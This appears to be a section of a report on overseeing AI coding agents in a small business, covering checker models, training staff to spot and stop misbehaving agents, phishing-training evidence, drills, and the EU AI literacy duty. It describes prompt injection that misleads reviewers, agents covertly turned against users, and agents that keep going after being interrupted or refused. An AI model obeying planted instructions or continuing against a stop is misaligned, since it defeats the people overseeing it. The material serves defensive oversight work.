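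A checker that runs on a different model from the agent can still make mistakes if both see the same misleading text. In the tests of Caper, the agent ran on a model from Z.ai and the checker on one from OpenAI. Without the record of effects, the checker blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins, because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous ones. With the record, it blocked 1.0 percent. An automated reviewer would probably also benefit from information the agent didn't write, such as the manager's original message and the emails produced by a test copy of the shop.

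The reviewer should read the agent's own summary last, if at all, for the same reason that Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier. The reviewer should also take its standing instructions from the approved version of the instruction file. Otherwise it might follow an instruction planted in the change it is checking, as some of the reviewers in Yang, He and Zhou's study did.

A warning from the reviewer can reasonably hold up a merge until an engineer has looked at it. If the reviewer finds nothing, an engineer still has to read the change.

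## Training staff and giving them a way to report

The support manager sometimes sees things the reviewing engineer never will, such as an odd question from the agent halfway through a task. This helps the shop only if the manager realises the question is odd and tells somebody who can act on it. Companies mostly try to achieve this through training.

### What training can teach without teaching programming

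Training can teach staff the rules, such as never putting customer records in a request. It can also teach them to notice problems, such as the agent mentioning a finance setting during a task about an email. When they notice a problem, they can learn to stop the agent and tell an engineer, even if forty customers are waiting for a reply.

Staff can learn the rules and what actions to take without knowing how to program. An hour is enough to explain which data is off limits and how to stop a task, and a company can check their understanding by having each person stop a test task. Noticing problems is harder to teach. The manager can learn to look out for an unfamiliar address, an extra item in a plan or a summary that doesn't match the preview, but engineers still have to find problems like an unsafe file reader in a diff, which a manager can't learn to spot in an afternoon.

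People who know that something is risky may still fail to notice when it goes wrong. When Li and colleagues secretly turned agents against their users, participants rated the attack on a medical report as the most serious of nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but only 7.3 percent of those who did that task had noticed anything unusual. They gave the rating afterwards, so they may not have been thinking about the danger while they worked.

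Short lessons can change how people question an AI system, but the effect has limits. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school pupils who had attended a brief workshop asked a chatbot more follow-up questions after vague prompts than pupils who hadn't. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people solved ranking problems with an AI assistant before and after one of two lessons on prompting. After the lesson, the assistant copied people's wrong rankings less directly, but its advice still reflected their mistakes. A manager who writes "the mistake must be in the email template" could likewise get an agent that agrees with them.

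*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes teaching people which errors to expect and how to notice when their attention is slipping. It also recommends that they regularly do their own work without AI. For the support manager, that could mean answering some refund questions by hand, so that they still know what a correct refund looks like. The paper does not report testing these proposals.

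### What a large trial of phishing training found

No published trial seems to have trained people to oversee agents and then measured whether they caught more problems. The closest large trial tested training against phishing, where an attacker sends an email that tricks people into clicking a harmful link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation.

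The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and gave either general advice or advice about that particular email. In the fifth group, they saw only an error message.

The average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 percent of people clicked on a message about their password, and 31 percent clicked on one about holiday policy. Everyone also had to take a yearly security course, but those who had taken it recently did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

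One likely reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24 percent of visits. People who never clicked also never saw a training page, so the 1.7 points measure the effect of the whole programme, not the effect of a good lesson on somebody who pays attention. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19 percent lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't complete it. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because people who completed static lessons showed no such benefit, but an interactive lesson also takes more persistence to finish.

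The trial doesn't rule out that teaching a small group of staff who start agents in person would work better than a web page they can close, but the effect might not last. In earlier research that Ho and colleagues review, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within four or five months, and in one study within a month. Another study found that training helped no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again, so the training may have helped more by reminding people than by teaching them.

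Managers may also be less suspicious of an agent than of a phishing email, because they asked for the agent's work and want it finished. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked better when they interrupted the task. With a notice at the start, 8.6 percent of people spotted something unusual, compared with 20 percent when a reminder accompanied every reply and 25 percent when an alert stopped them at a suspicious one. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes for this comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. The alert works only if software has already recognised the reply as suspicious. People who missed the attack despite the reminders or alerts often trusted the system more afterwards.

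### Practice and feedback

Giving people feedback on their own mistakes looks more promising. In the Python study of silent defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8 percent) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4 percent) in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect in 54.3 percent of tasks, up from 30.6 percent. The improvement remained after the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks.

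Everyone received the feedback, so the study can't show how much people would have improved without it. By the second round, they had practised with the editor and the agent and had learned what kind of fault to expect. After failing a task they thought they had done well, one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful when one task in three contains a hidden fault, but it may fade over months of ordinary work. Participants' confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 on the silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

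The benefit of seeing the agent fail may fade even faster. People resolved half of the silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 in 11 when a correct task came in between. However, that comparison is between twelve people and six. Overall, people did about as well before a visible failure as after one (39 and 40 percent), so the fading appears only when the researchers split an already small group. If the fading is real, one correct task may be enough to make people relax, and most tasks at work will look correct.

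Li and colleagues suggest a "security flight simulator", where people can experience fake attacks safely. In a questionnaire at the end of the session, over 90 percent of participants who had noticed an attack under one of the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. But these participants had needed the lesson least, and nobody checked what they did later.

Planting faults for practice is feasible on a large scale. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, studied 917 students in an introductory programming course over 2,636 sessions. Whenever the AI assistant wrote code that passed hidden tests, the system tried to replace it with a version containing a small fault. Students were more likely to edit the code themselves after a planted fault than after a failure caused by their own prompt, and more likely to succeed on the next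 attempt. Some said they had become more careful about checking.

These students knew from the failed tests that something was wrong, so they practised repairing faults more than noticing them. The study also compared two kinds of fault rather than students with and without the practice. A version for the support manager would need to use faults they can judge, such as an email that promises a partial refund to the wrong card, and let them find those faults without a failed test.

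### What epilot taught its staff

epilot's training was much simpler. Kuosmanen ran three one-hour sessions, one each for design, support and go-to-market staff, to demonstrate the tools and make sure everyone had access. Product managers didn't get a session because their engineering teams had already invited them to join in. Every team had active contributors within three weeks, so the sessions clearly helped people start tasks. Kuosmanen doesn't mention any practice in recognising a task that was going wrong.

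epilot's rules do more for oversight. Staff may use agents only in shared channels, so a colleague may notice what the person who started the agent misses. After the unreviewed release, epilot also published a guideline that sorts data into three colours. Customers' personal details and passwords are red, and nobody may share them with an AI system. Interview transcripts are yellow, so staff must remove identifying details before sharing them. Public documents are green.

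The guideline also tells staff not to paste untrusted content into a request and to disconnect outside tools when they aren't using them. Staff can follow both rules without understanding how prompt injection works. The first rule is awkward for a support team, though, because much of its work is passing on what customers have written. The refund manager could describe a complaint in their own words, which would also keep the customer's details out of the request.

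### Responsibility for work that the starter cannot judge

Another of epilot's rules is "You trigger the agent, you own the output", and the company allows no exceptions. The rule helps because somebody has to answer the reviewer's questions and check the new emails, and an agent's change can easily sit unfinished if nobody owns it.

Holding the support manager responsible for a security flaw in the diff would be unfair, because the company gave them the task knowing they couldn't read code. It also wouldn't make the code safer, and the manager might keep quiet after realising too late that they had ignored a warning. Dissanayake and colleagues argue that users who give the final approval aren't meaningfully responsible if they don't understand what they are approving. One of their participants ran the tests and then accepted code they only partly understood.

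The refund shop could divide responsibility by what each person can judge. The manager would be responsible for the request, checking the emails and promptly reporting anything odd. The engineer who approved the diff would be responsible for the code, and whoever set the agent's access rights would be responsible for what it could reach. If the manager followed the routine and still missed something, the shop should change the routine or the tool instead of blaming the manager.

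### What EU law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act also gives the companies it covers a legal duty concerning training. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them, whatever their size or industry. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the current text, which requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" and of others who operate AI on their behalf, such as contractors. The measures must take into account people's technical knowledge and how the company uses the system. The duty falls on the refund shop, not on the manager personally.

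This softer wording replaced the original duty on 27 July 2026, under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, so older guidance may describe a stricter duty. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), the original duty began to apply on 2 February 2025 and required companies to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in its note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the European Commission had wanted to remove the direct duty on companies altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this form.

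A company doesn't have to use a standard course, obtain certificates or guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of AI literacy. The European Commission says national market surveillance authorities enforce the article. Bundesnetzagentur recommends keeping records of the training and warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if somebody suffers harm. A general course on AI might largely meet the legal duty but still leave the support manager not knowing how to stop an agent.

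### A routine for the person who starts the task

The shop could fit the manager's instructions on one page. Nobody has tested this routine as a whole, but each step addresses a problem that researchers or companies have reported.

| Step | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Before the task | States the result they want, what must stay the same and what the agent must never do, for example "Change only the wording of the refund email. Don't send customer data outside the company." |
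| Signs that mean stop | The agent wants to delete something, use real customer records or a password, or contact an unfamiliar address. It starts on a part of the business that the request didn't mention, or carries on after a refusal. Somebody unexpected adds an instruction to the thread. |
| Stopping the agent | Uses the tool's stop control, or writes "stop" if there isn't one, then asks the engineer on duty to confirm that the agent has stopped and to leave its pull request unmerged. |
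| What to preserve | Takes a screenshot, and notes the time and the link to the thread. Deletes nothing, and doesn't ask the agent to tidy up or try again. |
| Whom to tell | Posts in the reporting channel, and phones the engineer on duty if data may already have left the company. |

An agent can be hard to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists several ways people lose control of agents, including having no easy way to pause one and finding that it continues after they interrupt it. An engineer should therefore test the stop control on a harmless task before giving anyone these instructions, and somebody on duty should be able to disable the agent's account. Leaving the pull request unmerged keeps a bad change from reaching customers, but it can't retrieve data the agent has already sent.

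The screenshot matters because Claude Tag updates its checklist by editing an earlier message, so the manager may not find what they saw ten minutes ago. The engineer also needs the session record. Many teams may have nobody looking after it, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20 percent of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions.

The reporting channel should be private and contain no agents. Claude Tag can search public channels while it works, so if the manager quoted a planted instruction in a public channel, the agent might find it during the next task.

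### How many reports will be false alarms

Most reports will turn out to be harmless, even if staff are good at this. Suppose the agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Suppose also that staff do as well as the people in Yan's study who approved every action, and so block 59.6 percent of the bad actions and 5.9 percent of the good ones:

10 × 0.596 = about 6 harmful actions stopped

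9,990 × 0.059 = about 589 harmless actions stopped

Only about one stop in a hundred would be justified, and four harmful actions would still get through. The 10 in 10,000 is an assumption, and staff may do worse at work than Yan's participants did, so it is worth seeing how the result changes with other numbers:

| What changes | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | Justified stops |
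|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 589 | 1 in 100 |
| Staff stop every harmful action | 10 | 589 | 1 in 60 |
| 100 actions are harmful instead of 10 | 60 | 584 | 1 in 11 |
| Staff stop only 1 percent of harmless actions | 6 | 100 | 1 in 18 |

If staff were perfectly vigilant, they would prevent four more harmful actions, but the engineers would get just as many false alarms. To reduce the engineers' workload, the shop has to help staff recognise what is normal, for instance by making the agent's messages clearer.

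If ten support staff each start two tasks a week, and each task involves 50 actions that somebody has to judge, the agents will take 10,000 such actions in ten weeks, which means about 60 stops a week. At five minutes per stop, an engineer would spend five hours a week on them, on top of nearly seven hours reviewing the finished changes. To reduce this, the shop could ask staff to report only the signs on the page and to settle smaller doubts themselves, for instance by repeating their request. It should still name an engineer for each day and a replacement for evenings, because a report that nobody reads until morning may come too late.

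The engineer should reply to every report, even if only to write "that folder is temporary, and the agent always empties it". The manager then gets feedback on a real case and may not need to ask next time. A week without reports doesn't show that the agents behaved well, since staff would miss four in ten harmful actions even at Yan's rates.

At these numbers, each starter would meet a harmful action about once every ten weeks and might never find out if they missed it. That is too rare to learn from, so the shop needs practice drills. An engineer could set up a task in the test copy of the shop in which the agent says it will send refund emails to an outside address. The engineer would then check whether the manager stops it and how long the report takes to reach somebody. If the effect of a failure fades as quickly as the Python study suggests, a short drill every few weeks makes more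 sense than a long course once a year.

Some drills should include actions that look odd but are harmless. Otherwise, staff could get a perfect score by stopping everything, and false alarms would rise. A larger company could first train a randomly chosen half of the staff who start agents, then give both halves the same test. Without that comparison, the company could mistake better scores on easier drills for progress, much as an unconvincing phishing email would have made the hospital staff look well trained.

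UC San Diego Health told employees that their results would not affect their employment. The refund shop should promise the same for drills and for real reports made in good faith. If 99 in 100 stops are false alarms, someone who has raised thirty without finding a real problem may be doing exactly what the company asked. If one person's reports take up a lot of time, an engineer should find out what keeps confusing that person.
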